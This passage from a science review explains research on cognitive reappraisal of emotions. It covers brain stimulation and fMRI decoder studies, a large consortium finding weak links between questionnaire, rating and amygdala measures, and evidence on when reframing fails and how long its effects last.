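He and colleagues randomly assigned 120 students in Shenzhen to two groups and analysed data from 117 of them. The coil targeted the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex in 59 students and the top of the head in the other 58, as a comparison that would feel similar. Each ten-minute session delivered short bursts at ten pulses a second, a pattern that usually makes the targeted area more excitable for a while afterwards.

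About a minute after each session, the students lay in the scanner and looked at 30 pictures of a group leaving someone out. During one scan, they imagined how they would feel in that person's place, and during the other, they reinterpreted the scene, for instance by supposing the group was talking about something that didn't interest them. They rated their negative feelings from 1 to 9.

| | Imagining: top of head | Imagining: prefrontal | Reappraising: top of head | Reappraising: prefrontal |
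|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | 5.02 | 4.97 | 3.32 | 2.72 |
| Right ventrolateral activity | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| Right amygdala activity | 1.03 | 1.14 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| Left insula activity | 0.29 | 0.28 | −0.32 | −0.60 |

Prefrontal stimulation made hardly any difference when students imagined being left out. When they reappraised, it lowered their negative feeling by a further 0.60 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and reduced activity in their amygdala and insula. So the stimulation helped when students were trying to reappraise, rather than simply making them calmer.

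Amygdala activity also fell sharply in the comparison group, unlike in Bo's data. The control instruction may explain much of this drop, because imagining oneself as the rejected person is probably more upsetting than just looking at the picture. Both groups had the same instruction, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

He and colleagues argue that the changes in prefrontal and deeper regions contribute to the relief. Their experiment supports this for the prefrontal cortex, which they stimulated. They didn't manipulate the amygdala separately, so the drop in its activity may have resulted from the students' relief or only accompanied it.

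They also tried to work out the route by which the prefrontal cortex affects the amygdala. They fitted 24 models to the scans, half with a direct route and half with a route through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. The models with the indirect route fitted better, but this method can only pick the best of the models that researchers give it. It is also unclear why the "ventrolateral" point around which they built the models lay about 43 millimetres from the point where they had aimed the coil. The effect of stimulation on reappraisal is therefore better established than the route.

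The same research group also tested the effect of disrupting the region. In *Different Roles of the Left and Right Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2022) delivered single pulses while people were reappraising pictures of social exclusion. Pulses to either the left or the right side made reappraisal harder. The opposite effects of disrupting and boosting the region are reassuring, but the case would be stronger if other laboratories replicated them and if they also appeared with other kinds of picture.

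### Telling reappraisal from acceptance

Most of these studies use still pictures and examine one brain region at a time. Jiang and colleagues showed short film clips to 59 people and trained brain decoders on activity across the whole brain. Before each upsetting clip, a cue told participants to react naturally, to accept their feelings without trying to control them, or to reappraise. Acceptance and reappraisal both lowered participants' ratings of negative feeling, and reappraisal lowered them more.

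To build the reappraisal decoder, the researchers gave a computer each person's average brain activity when reappraising and when reacting naturally. The computer assigned a weight to every voxel so that the weighted total was high for reappraisal and low for natural reactions. They then checked whether the weights could distinguish the two in a person whose scans the computer had not used. They built the acceptance decoder in the same way and tested both decoders on other people's scans, where guessing would be right half the time.

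| Test | Reappraisal decoder | Acceptance decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Film clips, original 59 people, each decoder on its own strategy | 83% | 78% |
| Film clips, 33 new people, each decoder on its own strategy | 88% | 70% |
| Regulating feelings about pictures, Bo's 358 people | 81% | 69% |
| Distancing from pictures, 45 people | 76% | 44% |
| Reappraising pain from heat, 33 people, visual regions left out | 76% | 61% (not reliably above chance) |

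The reappraisal decoder was trained on film clips, but it also worked on new people and on still pictures. It worked on pain only after the researchers left out the visual regions. Decoders that used voxels sampled from the whole brain did better than decoders limited to the prefrontal cortex or to any other single network.

The reappraisal and acceptance decoders don't fully separate the two strategies. Jiang and colleagues trained each decoder to distinguish its strategy from natural viewing, not from the other strategy. In the new group, the reappraisal decoder didn't respond reliably to acceptance, but the acceptance decoder did respond to reappraisal. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high score on the acceptance decoder which strategy someone is using.

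The reappraisal decoder may also partly detect effort, since Jiang and colleagues describe reappraisal as more demanding than acceptance. Researchers could test this by applying the decoder to people doing an equally hard task that doesn't involve reinterpreting the clip, such as remembering a string of letters.

A third decoder, trained to detect negative emotion, makes the results harder to interpret. It distinguished upsetting clips from neutral ones in all 33 new people, but did poorly at distinguishing regulated feelings from unregulated ones. The reappraisal decoder therefore seems to detect something other than a weaker version of that emotional pattern. People's emotions may have changed less than their ratings did, or the emotion decoder may be good at detecting whether an emotion is present but poor at measuring its strength.

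In this study, the amygdala was less active during reappraisal, consistent with the older account. It was more active during acceptance, even though acceptance also made people feel less negative. Amygdala activity is therefore a poor measure of whether someone feels better, since people can report relief when it falls, when it rises and, as in Bo's data, when it stays the same.

### Reappraising a feeling and naming it

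A person whose prefrontal activity rises and amygdala activity falls may not have reappraised anything. Burklund, Creswell and colleagues (2014), in *The common and distinct neural bases of affect labeling and reappraisal*, scanned 39 healthy adults aged 55 to 75 as they looked at unpleasant pictures. In some blocks they just looked, and in others they reappraised, for example by thinking that a woman in hospital would soon be well. In the labelling blocks, they chose the word that best described their own feeling from three options, such as "sad", "anxious" and "other", without being asked to feel any better.

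Participants rated unpleasantness from 0 to 3, averaging 2.24 when they just looked, 1.96 when they labelled and 1.75 when they reappraised. Labelling and reappraising both raised activity in the ventrolateral and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and both lowered amygdala activity by similar amounts. Several outer prefrontal regions were more active during labelling, and none was more active during reappraisal, although Burklund and colleagues had expected reappraisal to engage the prefrontal cortex more widely.

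Labelling an emotion and reappraising it both require a person to look inward, find words and choose among them. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* points out that the regions such studies identify also serve attention, working memory and language. In the study by Burklund and colleagues, participants had to press a button when labelling but not when reappraising. The researchers used a shape-matching task to check whether the button presses explained the extra prefrontal activity, and for the ventrolateral regions they apparently did not. But participants may also have paid more attention when labelling because the researchers could see their answers.

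Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The researchers used each set of pictures for the same condition with every participant. They had matched the sets for content, unpleasantness and arousal, but a slightly milder set could still have lowered both the ratings and the amygdala response. They also did not measure whether participants did only what the instructions asked. Someone who labels her feeling may easily go on to reappraise it ("I feel anxious, but it's only a photograph").

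The same mixture occurs in therapy. The woman with the phone wrote "Hurt, 80 out of 100" in her thought record before she examined any evidence about her friend. Some of the relief she reported at the end may have come from naming the feeling.

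## Do the different measures of reappraisal agree with one another?

The measures hardly agree when researchers use them to compare people. People who say they often reappraise report barely more relief than others in the picture task, and people who report a lot of relief show only slightly larger drops in amygdala activity. The best evidence comes from a study by Sicorello and colleagues, published in *Nature* in October 2026.

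### Forty datasets, one protocol

Researchers had often assumed that people who are good at reappraising would report doing it often, show larger drops in their ratings and amygdala activity than other people, and have a more active prefrontal cortex. The studies behind this assumption had a median of only 25 participants, and in a sample that small, only a correlation of about 0.40 or more passes the usual significance test.

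Sicorello's team formed a consortium to gather a sample large enough to detect a correlation of 0.10, and registered its plan in advance. It wrote to the researchers behind 64 suitable studies and advertised through academic societies. In total, 32 research teams contributed 40 datasets, with up to 2,175 healthy participants. For 31 of the datasets, the teams said they had never run any of the main analyses, so their decision to take part is unlikely to have depended on the results.

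Each team followed the same protocol to score its participants on three measures: a questionnaire, usually the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire; reappraisal success; and amygdala reduction, or how much amygdala activity fell from viewing to reappraising. The teams then correlated the scores within their own datasets, and the consortium pooled the results.

| Scores compared | Correlation (r) | 95% confidence interval | People |
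|---|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal success and amygdala reduction | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 1,377 |
| Questionnaire and reappraisal success | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1,397 |
| Questionnaire and amygdala reduction | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 1,833 |

Only the correlation of 0.08 differs reliably from zero. It is so small that the two scores share about 0.6% of their variance (0.08²), and a single study would need 1,105 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even this weak correlation may not reflect skill at reappraising, because people who react strongly to unpleasant pictures have more room to drop on both scores.

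The Bayes factors favour no link between the questionnaires and the other measures, by about 6 to 1 for ratings and by more than 100 to 1 for the amygdala. This might be because most of the questionnaires ask how often people reappraise, not how well. But self-rated ability also matched poorly in the three studies that asked about it, which included 444 people. It correlated strongly with how often people said they reappraised (0.67) but hardly at all with their reappraisal success (0.05). People who rated their ability higher even had slightly smaller amygdala reductions (−0.12). Either people are poor judges of their own ability, or the picture task doesn't test the ability they have in mind.

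### No link to prefrontal activity

The consortium also measured how much more active two networks of control regions became when each person reappraised. An earlier meta-analysis had linked these networks, which are mostly in the prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex, to regulation. The increase in activity had correlations of 0.03 or less with questionnaire scores and with reappraisal success, each based on about 2,000 people.

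Amygdala activity did correlate with activity in these networks, but the correlations were positive (0.29 and 0.24 for the two networks). If control regions calm the amygdala, people with more activity in those regions should have less in the amygdala.

Elsewhere in the brain, people with greater reappraisal success had slightly less activity in regions that handle touch, movement and attention, with correlations averaging −0.11. This result covered 86 of roughly 180,000 voxels in the full analysis, but 587 after the researchers removed one large dataset from the early COVID-19 pandemic.

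Clinicians have sometimes explained emotional problems as weak prefrontal control. Carmen Morawetz, one of the study's leaders, warns in News.at's *Hirnaktivität lässt nur bedingt auf Gefühlsregulation schließen* (2026) that low prefrontal activity is not a sign of disturbed emotion regulation. But the consortium studied only healthy people, so the links could be stronger among patients, who differ more from one another.

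### Three brain decoders in four samples

A single region may be too crude a measure, so the consortium tested three published brain decoders on its four largest samples, with 730 people in total. Two of the decoders were trained on one of these samples, so the consortium tested them only on the other three, which included about 550 people.

Chang, Gianaros and colleagues introduced the negative-affect decoder in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (2015). They trained it on scans of 121 people who viewed pictures and rated how bad they felt from 1 to 5. They tested it on 61 others, averaging each person's scans for each rating. Within each person, the decoder's output correlated with the ratings at 0.92 on average, compared with 0.31 for amygdala activity alone. The decoder could also distinguish the distress caused by a picture from physical pain.

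The table gives effect sizes (d) for two decoders and two simpler measures. Jiang and colleagues trained the reappraisal decoder on film clips. The ability decoder was meant to predict which people reappraise most successfully.

| Measure | Viewing unpleasant pictures, compared with neutral ones | Reappraising, compared with viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-affect decoder | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Reappraisal decoder | −0.41 | 0.30 |
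| Ability decoder | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| Amygdala | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Control regions | 0.22 | 0.37 |

People reported feeling better when they reappraised, but the output of the negative-affect decoder rose slightly instead of falling. They may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Another possible explanation is that the decoder was trained only on people viewing pictures, and people who find a picture upsetting probably also look at it closely and think about it. Reappraisal requires close attention too, so it could raise the decoder's output even as the feeling eased. Jiang and colleagues also tested Chang's decoder on their film clips and found that it was poor at distinguishing regulated from unregulated feelings.

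The reappraisal decoder's score rose during reappraisal, as it should, but fell by more when people merely viewed something unpleasant. A low score could therefore mean that a person is upset or simply that she isn't reappraising. The effect of 0.30 may seem small for a decoder that had correctly identified reappraisal 81% of the time in Bo's Pittsburgh data, which make up two of these four samples. The results differ partly because Jiang's team compared each person with herself, while the consortium divided the change by the spread between people.

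The amygdala result agrees with Bo's finding of no change during reappraisal, but the two findings aren't fully independent because some participants overlap. Averaging over time could hide a late drop like the one Pierce and colleagues saw, but Bo, Wager and colleagues also used the Pittsburgh data to track the response over time in seven parts of the amygdala. Activity in one part, the centromedial amygdala, continued into the rating period, but reappraisal did not reliably alter how the response changed over time.

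The increase in the control regions during reappraisal depended heavily on one sample. Without it, the effect fell from 0.37 to 0.08, too small to distinguish from no change.

None of the decoders, including the ability decoder trained for this purpose, could identify the better reappraisers. Their correlations with questionnaire scores and reappraisal success were all 0.06 or less in size, and the confidence intervals excluded anything above 0.15. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* (2021) reports a similar failure. The negative-affect decoder separated unpleasant from neutral pictures very well (d = 2.07), but the decoders tested did not separate women with serious trouble regulating their emotions from healthy women.

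### How a measure can work within people and fail between them

A decoder can follow one person's feelings closely and still be useless for comparing people. Suppose that a brain signal tracks feeling perfectly in three people, but that Ben's brain produces three units of signal for every point on the rating scale, while Ana's and Cleo's produce one. These numbers are invented:

| | Rating: viewing → reappraising | Fall in rating | Signal: viewing → reappraising | Fall in signal |
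|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 → 3 | 1 | 12 → 9 | 3 |
| Ana | 6 → 4 | 2 | 6 → 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 5 → 2 | 3 | 5 → 2 | 3 |

The signal falls whenever a person feels better, so a researcher could use it to check whether Ben's reappraisal is working, but not to compare how much relief he and Cleo get. Their signals fall by the same amount, although Cleo's relief is three times as large. Across the three people, the correlation between the fall in rating and the fall in signal is exactly zero.

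The two kinds of relationship can run in opposite directions. People who often reappraise tend to report greater well-being than people who rarely do. But a given person is most likely to reappraise when something has gone wrong, so their reappraisals may coincide with their worst moods.

Real scans predict emotional changes within a person much better than lasting emotional differences between people. Sicorello, Gianaros and colleagues (2026), in *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions*, scanned 338 people as they viewed unpleasant and neutral scenes. Decoders predicted changes in a person's own ratings with an average correlation of 0.88. None of the 1,176 models used to predict lasting differences between people did better than about 0.30.

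Averaging raises the within-person figures. When Chang's team predicted the rating of each picture separately, the correlation was 0.66, which is still far better than any prediction about differences between people.

### Why people's scores disagree

Sicorello and colleagues give several reasons for the disagreement. A questionnaire asks about habits in daily life, where people must decide for themselves to reappraise, while the picture task tests only how well they do it on request. A high questionnaire score could also mean that someone reappraises often because they have a lot to be upset about.

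The picture task is also better at producing differences between conditions than between people. In the Pittsburgh samples, only 7–8% of the variation in single ratings was between people, and the rest was between trials for the same person. If people hardly differ on a measure, it can't correlate strongly with anything else about them.

This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The number of observations implies that the researchers included all 45 trials for each person, and anyone will rate a neutral picture very differently from a bloody one. Researchers also average many trials to calculate reappraisal success, which removes some of the variation within people.

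Brain activity had the opposite pattern, and about 60% of its variation was between people. But a stable overall level doesn't guarantee a stable response. In the study of emotional dispositions, the amygdala's response in one half of the data correlated at only 0.29 with its response in the other half.

Unreliable measures weaken the correlation between them. The highest correlation expected between two measures is √(reliability of one × reliability of the other). The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire has a test-retest reliability of 0.69 over three months, and the amygdala's response to pictures has a reliability of 0.29, so even a perfect correlation between the two would appear as √(0.29 × 0.69), or about 0.45. The consortium's confidence interval for this link has an upper limit of 0.06, which would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.06 / 0.45 = 0.13. Unreliable measurement could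 therefore obscure a weak link, but probably not a strong one, unless the amygdala's response to reappraisal is much less reliable than its response to pictures.

Comparisons of brain activity have a further problem, which is that people whose signal rises strongly in one region tend to have a strong rise almost everywhere. The consortium found that people's amygdala activity during reappraisal correlated positively with activity in more than 170,000 voxels in the rest of the brain and negatively with only one. In a separate set of 33 people, the average correlation between any two of 489 regions was 0.58. The average was 0.37 in 18 studies of pain, negative emotion and cognitive control, so the pattern isn't specific to reappraisal. Differences in people's blood vessels may partly explain it, since fMRI measures blood oxygen.

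Subtracting the viewing condition does not remove this pattern. Suppose reappraisal raises prefrontal activity by one unit and lowers amygdala activity by one unit in everyone. Suppose also that, for reasons unrelated to emotion, the signal across the whole brain rises by three units when Ana reappraises and falls by three when Ben does. Ana's scan will show changes of +4 in the prefrontal cortex and +2 in the amygdala, and Ben's will show −2 and −4. A researcher comparing them would conclude that more prefrontal activity goes with more amygdala activity, although reappraisal changed activity in the two regions in opposite directions in both people.

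This could explain why the consortium found a positive link between the amygdala and the control regions. It also means the result can't rule out the older theory that prefrontal control reduces amygdala activity within each person.

Finally, people may use different brain regions to reach the same result. One person might rely more on language to find a new interpretation, and another on mental images. But the regions must overlap somewhat, because decoders trained on some people work on others.

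### Whole-brain patterns that do track success

Measures of the brain's overall pattern have done somewhat better. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* (Ruien Wang and colleagues, *PLOS Biology*, April 2026) uses a gradient, a map that places every part of the brain on a scale. The scale runs from areas that process sight, touch and movement to areas that combine many kinds of information. The map came from scans of other people at rest.

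The researchers calculated how closely each person's brain activity matched this map, once during viewing and once during reappraisal. The difference between the two shows how far the person's activity shifted towards the areas that combine information. People whose activity shifted more had greater reappraisal success, both among the 358 people from Pittsburgh and among 263 people from seven other studies.

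The published test results imply correlations of only about 0.19 and 0.23 between the shift and success, after adjusting for factors such as age and how strongly people reacted when viewing. The researchers' full model predicted success better, with correlations of 0.50 in the Pittsburgh sample and 0.32 in the other. But the model also used people's ratings during viewing. Those ratings are used to calculate reappraisal success, so they would help predict it even without a scan. In the Pittsburgh sample, they predicted success much better than the shift did.

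These results are compatible with those of the consortium, whose data include the same Pittsburgh participants. Wang and colleagues found no single region whose shift tracked success, and no link between the shifts and questionnaire scores. The gradient measure may succeed because it compares patterns by correlation, which stays the same if activity doubles everywhere or rises by the same amount everywhere. It is therefore unaffected by much of the difference in overall response that makes comparisons of single regions unreliable.

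The shifts may also matter in daily life. For a week, 55 of the participants reported their mood on their phones up to five times a day, and those with larger shifts reported better moods. The sample is small, though, and generally cheerful people may find the picture task easier.

Two other studies report similar links. In *Segregation of three resting-state brain networks predicts reappraisal success across the lifespan*, Pierce and Neta (2025) scanned 227 people aged 6 to 80 at rest. Reappraisal success was related to how distinct three of 13 brain networks were from the rest of the brain. Herzog (2025) studied people with major depression. Those who showed a stronger reappraisal pattern when told to distance themselves from a bad memory felt less bad after daily stresses, though the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.029).

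None of these patterns is precise enough to assess an individual. With a correlation of 0.2, a person whose shift is above average has about a 56% chance of above-average reappraisal success, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

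## When does reframing fail, and how long do its effects last?

The same person may reframe one upsetting event easily and fail to reframe the next. People often turn to other strategies when an emotion is strong or the situation is hard to interpret differently, and reframing seems to help less when they don't believe the new interpretation. The evidence that mental capacity and control over the situation matter is less clear than psychologists expected. Researchers are also unsure how long the benefits last.

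### Strong emotions

In the usual picture task, the researcher tells people which strategy to use. In the three experiments of *Emotion-Regulation Choice* (2011), Gal Sheppes and colleagues instead let participants choose between reappraisal and distraction for handling unpleasant pictures or unpredictable electric shocks. Participants preferred reappraisal when the picture or shock was mild and distraction when it was strong.

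Sheppes's explanation is that distraction blocks an emotion before it intensifies, while reappraisal has to work against the emotion but may have benefits later. In *Emotion regulation choice*, an overview of this research, he reports that people kept to these preferences even when experimenters offered them a lot of money to choose the other strategy. People also seem to consider the later benefits, since they often choose reappraisal if they expect to see the same material several times, according to *Regulating the blink*.

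Other laboratories have found the same pattern. Matthews, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the determinants of emotion regulation choice*, pooled the evidence and found a correlation of 0.46 to 0.61 between intensity and choice of strategy, which is very large for this field. In *Flexible emotion regulatory selection when coping with COVID-19-related threats during quarantine*, 65 of 75 people chose distraction more often for severe threats than for mild ones. *Emotion regulation fast or slow* (2025) calls the effect robust and tries to state the theory behind it mathematically.

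The choice between only two strategies may make the pattern look simpler than it is. *Depletion Effects Reduce the Preference for Distraction (but Not Reappraisal)* gave 51 people a third option, which was just to watch:

| | Distraction | Reappraisal | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild situations | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Intense situations | 46% | 38% | 16% |

People chose distraction more often in intense situations than in milder ones, but they chose reappraisal about equally often in both. Most of the increase in distraction came from people choosing less often to simply watch. When an experiment offers only distraction and reappraisal, someone who would rather just look at a mild picture may pick reappraisal because it lets her keep looking. *Effects of intensity on emotion regulation strategy preferences are emotion-specific* tested 401 students and found that intensity affected their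 choices differently for disgust and for fear.

The laboratory pattern did not appear in *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi-naturalistic context*, in which Mitchell, Stasiak and colleagues sent people through a haunted house with professional actors for about an hour. The participants had no training in emotion regulation. About six days later, they each recalled ten events and described in their own words how they had handled their feelings. Emotional intensity didn't predict whether they had used distraction or reappraisal, either in the first group of 47 people or in a second group of 118. Another 152 people read about the first group's experiences and predicted which strategies they would have used, and their predictions did match the laboratory pattern.

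So the choice experiments may partly measure people's beliefs about which strategy suits a strong emotion. But the haunted house study is a weak test of the opposite view. In the first group, only 32 people reported using either strategy on a negative emotion, and those emotions averaged 5.55 out of 7 in intensity, which left few mild ones for comparison. People may also have forgotten what they did.

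Even a reliable preference for distraction wouldn't show that reappraisal stops working. *Acting against your own interests* criticises researchers for assuming that people choose the strategy that serves them best, and cites an experiment in which people's predictions of how much they would enjoy ice cream didn't correlate with how much they enjoyed it. In the experiment by Ochsner and colleagues, reappraisal substantially lowered ratings even for the most upsetting pictures. There is therefore better evidence that high intensity makes people less willing to reappraise than that it makes reappraisal less effective.

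### Situations with few other readings

The woman with the phone can reinterpret her friend's silence because it fits many explanations. If the friend had written "I don't want to see you any more", she would have far fewer ways to reinterpret it. Suri, Sheppes and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Regulation Choice*, use the term "reappraisal affordances" for the opportunities a situation offers for reinterpretation. They found that these affordances strongly influenced whether people chose reappraisal, even after accounting for the type and intensity of the emotion.

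This gives another possible reason why people avoid reappraisal as pictures become more upsetting. A photograph of a severed hand is more upsetting than one of a frowning stranger, but it also allows fewer harmless explanations. An experiment that compares the two can't show whether people avoid reappraisal because the picture is more intense or because it has fewer alternative explanations.

Researchers have found it difficult to separate the effect of affordances, the opportunities a situation offers for reappraisal, from other influences on people's choices. Horst, Stoney and Ortner (2019), in *A Replication and Extension of Suri Et Al. (2017)*, confirmed that the original scenarios differed in affordances, but found that they also produced different appraisals and different motives for regulating emotion. Any of these differences could have affected people's choices. In a later preregistered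 replication with 315 people, participants thought the stories written to offer more opportunities for reappraisal actually offered fewer. It is plausible that affordances influence people's choices, but researchers need better material to measure how much.

A situation that resists reinterpretation may still allow distancing, even after a rejection as clear as that one.

### Reframes people don't believe

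A situation may allow a milder reading that a particular person can't accept. *Personalizing Reappraisal* tested this in three studies with 444 people. In the first two, participants reappraised unpleasant material in ways that fitted different beliefs. They found reappraisals that fitted their own beliefs more believable, and those reappraisals improved their feelings more. In the third, people ranked ready-made reappraisals, and their rankings varied substantially.

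A therapist who gives every patient the same comforting thought will help some more than others. For example, a patient who generally trusts people may believe the thought "she is busy", while one who expects rejection will need stronger evidence.

The results don't establish that believing a reframing makes it work. A thought that fits people's beliefs may also come to mind more easily, leaving them more time to use it. They may also judge a thought more believable because it made them feel better. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving people the same reappraisal with stronger or weaker evidence and checking whether their feelings change with their belief.

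### Mental capacity

Psychologists often divide cognitive control into three executive functions: holding back a habitual response (inhibition), replacing outdated information in working memory (updating) and moving between tasks (shifting). If reappraisal is a form of cognitive control, people who do well on tests of these functions should be better at reappraisal.

*Rethinking the link between cognitive control and emotion regulation* found that people with stronger executive functions reappraised slightly more often and more effectively, with all the notable correlations below 0.15. The link appeared for inhibition and updating but not for shifting, and it was stronger for how well people reappraised than for how often. An earlier meta-analysis of 59 samples and 4,703 people found slightly larger correlations, from 0.13 to 0.19, for all three abilities. In that analysis, inhibition was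 more closely related to reappraisal when the inhibition test used emotional material.

With a correlation of 0.15, a person with above-average executive function has about a 55% chance of being above average at reappraising, compared with 50% if there were no link. Unreliable tests may make the link look weaker than it is, but these results give clinicians little reason to use a memory or inhibition test to decide who can learn to reframe.

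Mental capacity may still matter more within one person than between people. In the experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues, people reappraised less effectively while holding a lot in memory. Someone may reframe well on most evenings but badly while she is also trying to finish her tax return, even if her score on a memory test is almost no help in predicting how well she reframes compared with others.

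### Problems people can solve

Reframing may also do harm when it removes a useful reason to act, such as hurt that would have prompted the woman to ring her friend. If her friend has died, there is nothing to repair, and she loses nothing by finding a less painful way to think about the death.

Troy and colleagues (2013) found that reappraisal was related to better outcomes among people under stress they couldn't control, and to worse outcomes when they could control it. This suggested that people should be better off if they save reappraisal for situations they can't change. Haines, Gleeson and colleagues (2016), in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, tested the idea in daily life with 74 people. Those who reappraised more when they had less control, which the researchers called "strategy-situation fit", reported greater well-being.

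*Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"* (Willroth et al., 2025) repeated the study with 285 American adults and found no evidence that fit was related to well-being, even after accounting for likely confounders and moderators. A study of 74 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.32, while a study of 285 has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.17. The replication therefore makes a strong link unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

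*Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance* raises a similar doubt about another kind of fit, between the strategy a person uses and how bad she feels. This may be partly because fit is hard to measure. Researchers have to estimate how each person's use of reappraisal changes with her circumstances, and a few dozen reports may be too few for a stable estimate.

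Neither result directly contradicts Troy and colleagues, who did not study how individuals adjust their strategies between situations. But the advice to use reappraisal for problems people can't control now has little support from studies of daily life.

How well a strategy suits the person may matter more. Wenzel, Philippi and Kaurin (2025) combined 13 studies with 1,798 people and more than 160,000 observations. According to the University of Wuppertal, they found little evidence of a general skill at regulating emotion across strategies. Well-being was higher among people who used the strategies they could carry out successfully. This result is correlational, so people may also find their strategies easier to use when their lives are going well.

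### After the instruction ends

While someone is reappraising a picture, her mental effort and her wish to please the researcher (demand) can both affect the measurements. If she sees the picture again a week later with no instruction, she is no longer making that effort. Demand also has much less influence, because to please the researcher she would have to remember what she had done with each of dozens of pictures.

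If a participant came to believe that the man in the hospital bed was recovering, the picture should still upset her less after the delay. If she only distracted herself or gave a lower rating, she should react as strongly as before. A lasting change is therefore better evidence of a new interpretation than a rating given seconds after the instruction.

A lasting effect isn't conclusive evidence that a person believed the new interpretation, because people get used to pictures they have seen before. They may also start reappraising again without being asked, or come to associate a picture with the calm they felt while looking at it. The absence of a lasting effect isn't conclusive either, since a person may believe a new interpretation for eight seconds and then forget it.

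### The amygdala rebound

Walter, von Kalckreuth and colleagues (2009), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Voluntary Emotion Regulation*, studied the first seconds after reappraisal. They scanned 18 women who viewed pictures for eight seconds while either letting their feelings come or distancing themselves. The women then stopped regulating and relaxed for 20 seconds. Distancing lowered amygdala activity during unpleasant pictures, but the activity rose again once the women stopped distancing.

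Walter and colleagues compared this rebound to the way a suppressed thought comes back. Women who said they often tried to suppress thoughts had a larger rebound (r = 0.48). With 18 people, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to pass the usual two-sided test, so this one barely passes.

If the comparison is right, distancing may only postpone an emotion. But later experiments in Dresden make this less convincing. Diers, Dörfel and colleagues (2021), in *Should we keep some distance from distancing?*, scanned 46 people and also found higher amygdala activity just after distancing, even when the pictures were neutral and people had little emotion to postpone. Activity peaked a second time after the picture disappeared, whether or not people had distanced themselves, so the amygdala may partly respond to the change on the screen.

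Whether a rebound appears also depends on how researchers analyse the scans. In the 2021 experiment, amygdala activity was higher after distancing only when the team modelled the response as sustained. Diers, Gärtner and colleagues (2023) tested a new sample in *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* and detected a rebound only when they modelled the response as brief. Scheffel, Diers and colleagues (2019) reported a marginal rebound in *Cognitive emotion regulation and personality*, but their 76 participants were drawn from the same two Dresden samples, so this isn't a third replication.

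Pierce and colleagues found that amygdala activity instead fell after the picture left the screen. Their participants were rating their feelings at that point, while Walter's were relaxing. Until researchers vary what people do after the picture, it will be hard to tell whether a rebound reflects a returning emotion.

### Minutes and days later

Ten minutes after the first task, Walter and colleagues showed the women the same pictures for one second each and asked them just to look. Their amygdala responded less to the unpleasant pictures they had distanced themselves from. This reduction was smaller in women with a larger rebound.

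In *Getting Over It*, Denny, Inhoff and colleagues (2015) tested whether repeating reappraisal makes its effect last. Participants distanced themselves from some unpleasant pictures three times on the first day and once in the scanner on the second. They looked at other pictures just as often without reappraising, and saw a third set only on the second day. A week later, 17 people viewed all these kinds of picture again, mixed with new ones, for two seconds each.

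The right amygdala responded less to pictures that people had reappraised four times than to any other unpleasant pictures. A single reappraisal had no reliable lasting effect. Familiarity alone can't explain the result, because people had seen some of the comparison pictures equally often. Denny and colleagues also found that prefrontal activity was no higher for pictures people had repeatedly reappraised than for pictures they had repeatedly looked at, which suggests that the response had changed without further effort to reappraise.

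The Dresden experiments did not reproduce the lasting benefit that Walter found. The table compares later amygdala responses to pictures people had distanced themselves from and pictures they had viewed naturally.

| Experiment | People | Times distanced | Delay | Later amygdala response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues | 18 | 1 | 10 minutes | Lower |
| Denny and colleagues | 17 | 1 | 1 week | No reliable difference |
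| Denny and colleagues | 17 | 4 | 1 week | Lower |
| Diers and colleagues, 2021 | 46 | 1 | 10 minutes | Higher |
| Diers and colleagues, 2021 | 30 | 1 | 1 week | Higher overall, but not reliably for unpleasant pictures alone |
| Diers and colleagues, 2023 | Up to 47 | 1 | 10 minutes | No reliable difference |
| Diers and colleagues, 2023 | 30 | 1 | 1 week | No reliable difference |

Ten minutes after a single attempt at reappraisal, one experiment found a lower amygdala response, one found a higher response and one found no difference. Differences in method don't easily explain this, since the designs were similar and Henrik Walter worked on all three. The 2023 ten-minute result is especially hard to interpret because the amygdala didn't respond more to unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones at that point. A week later it again responded more to unpleasant pictures, but 30 people are too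 few to detect a small effect of reappraisal.

The results after a week are easier to reconcile, because none of the experiments found a lasting benefit from a single attempt at distancing. Only Denny's team tested four attempts, and their positive result may depend on that repetition or may be a chance finding in a small sample. Telling which would take a larger replication.

None of these three teams asked people how they felt when they saw the pictures again. This is a serious gap because amygdala activity is a poor guide to whether someone feels better. Other experiments did ask, including one described by Diers and colleagues in which people still felt less bad a day after reinterpreting pictures, while distraction had no lasting effect. This fits the idea that reinterpretation, unlike distraction, changes the meaning of a picture. But the lasting brain differences were in prefrontal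 regions, so some people may have been reappraising again.

In an experiment by Andrea Hermann and colleagues, people reported less negative feeling a week after reinterpreting pictures, even though their amygdala responded more strongly. Distancing had no lasting effect on either measure. Reinterpretation might last longer because a new story can remain associated with the picture, while the viewer can easily give up a detached standpoint. But Hermann's team found no reliable difference when they compared the two strategies directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

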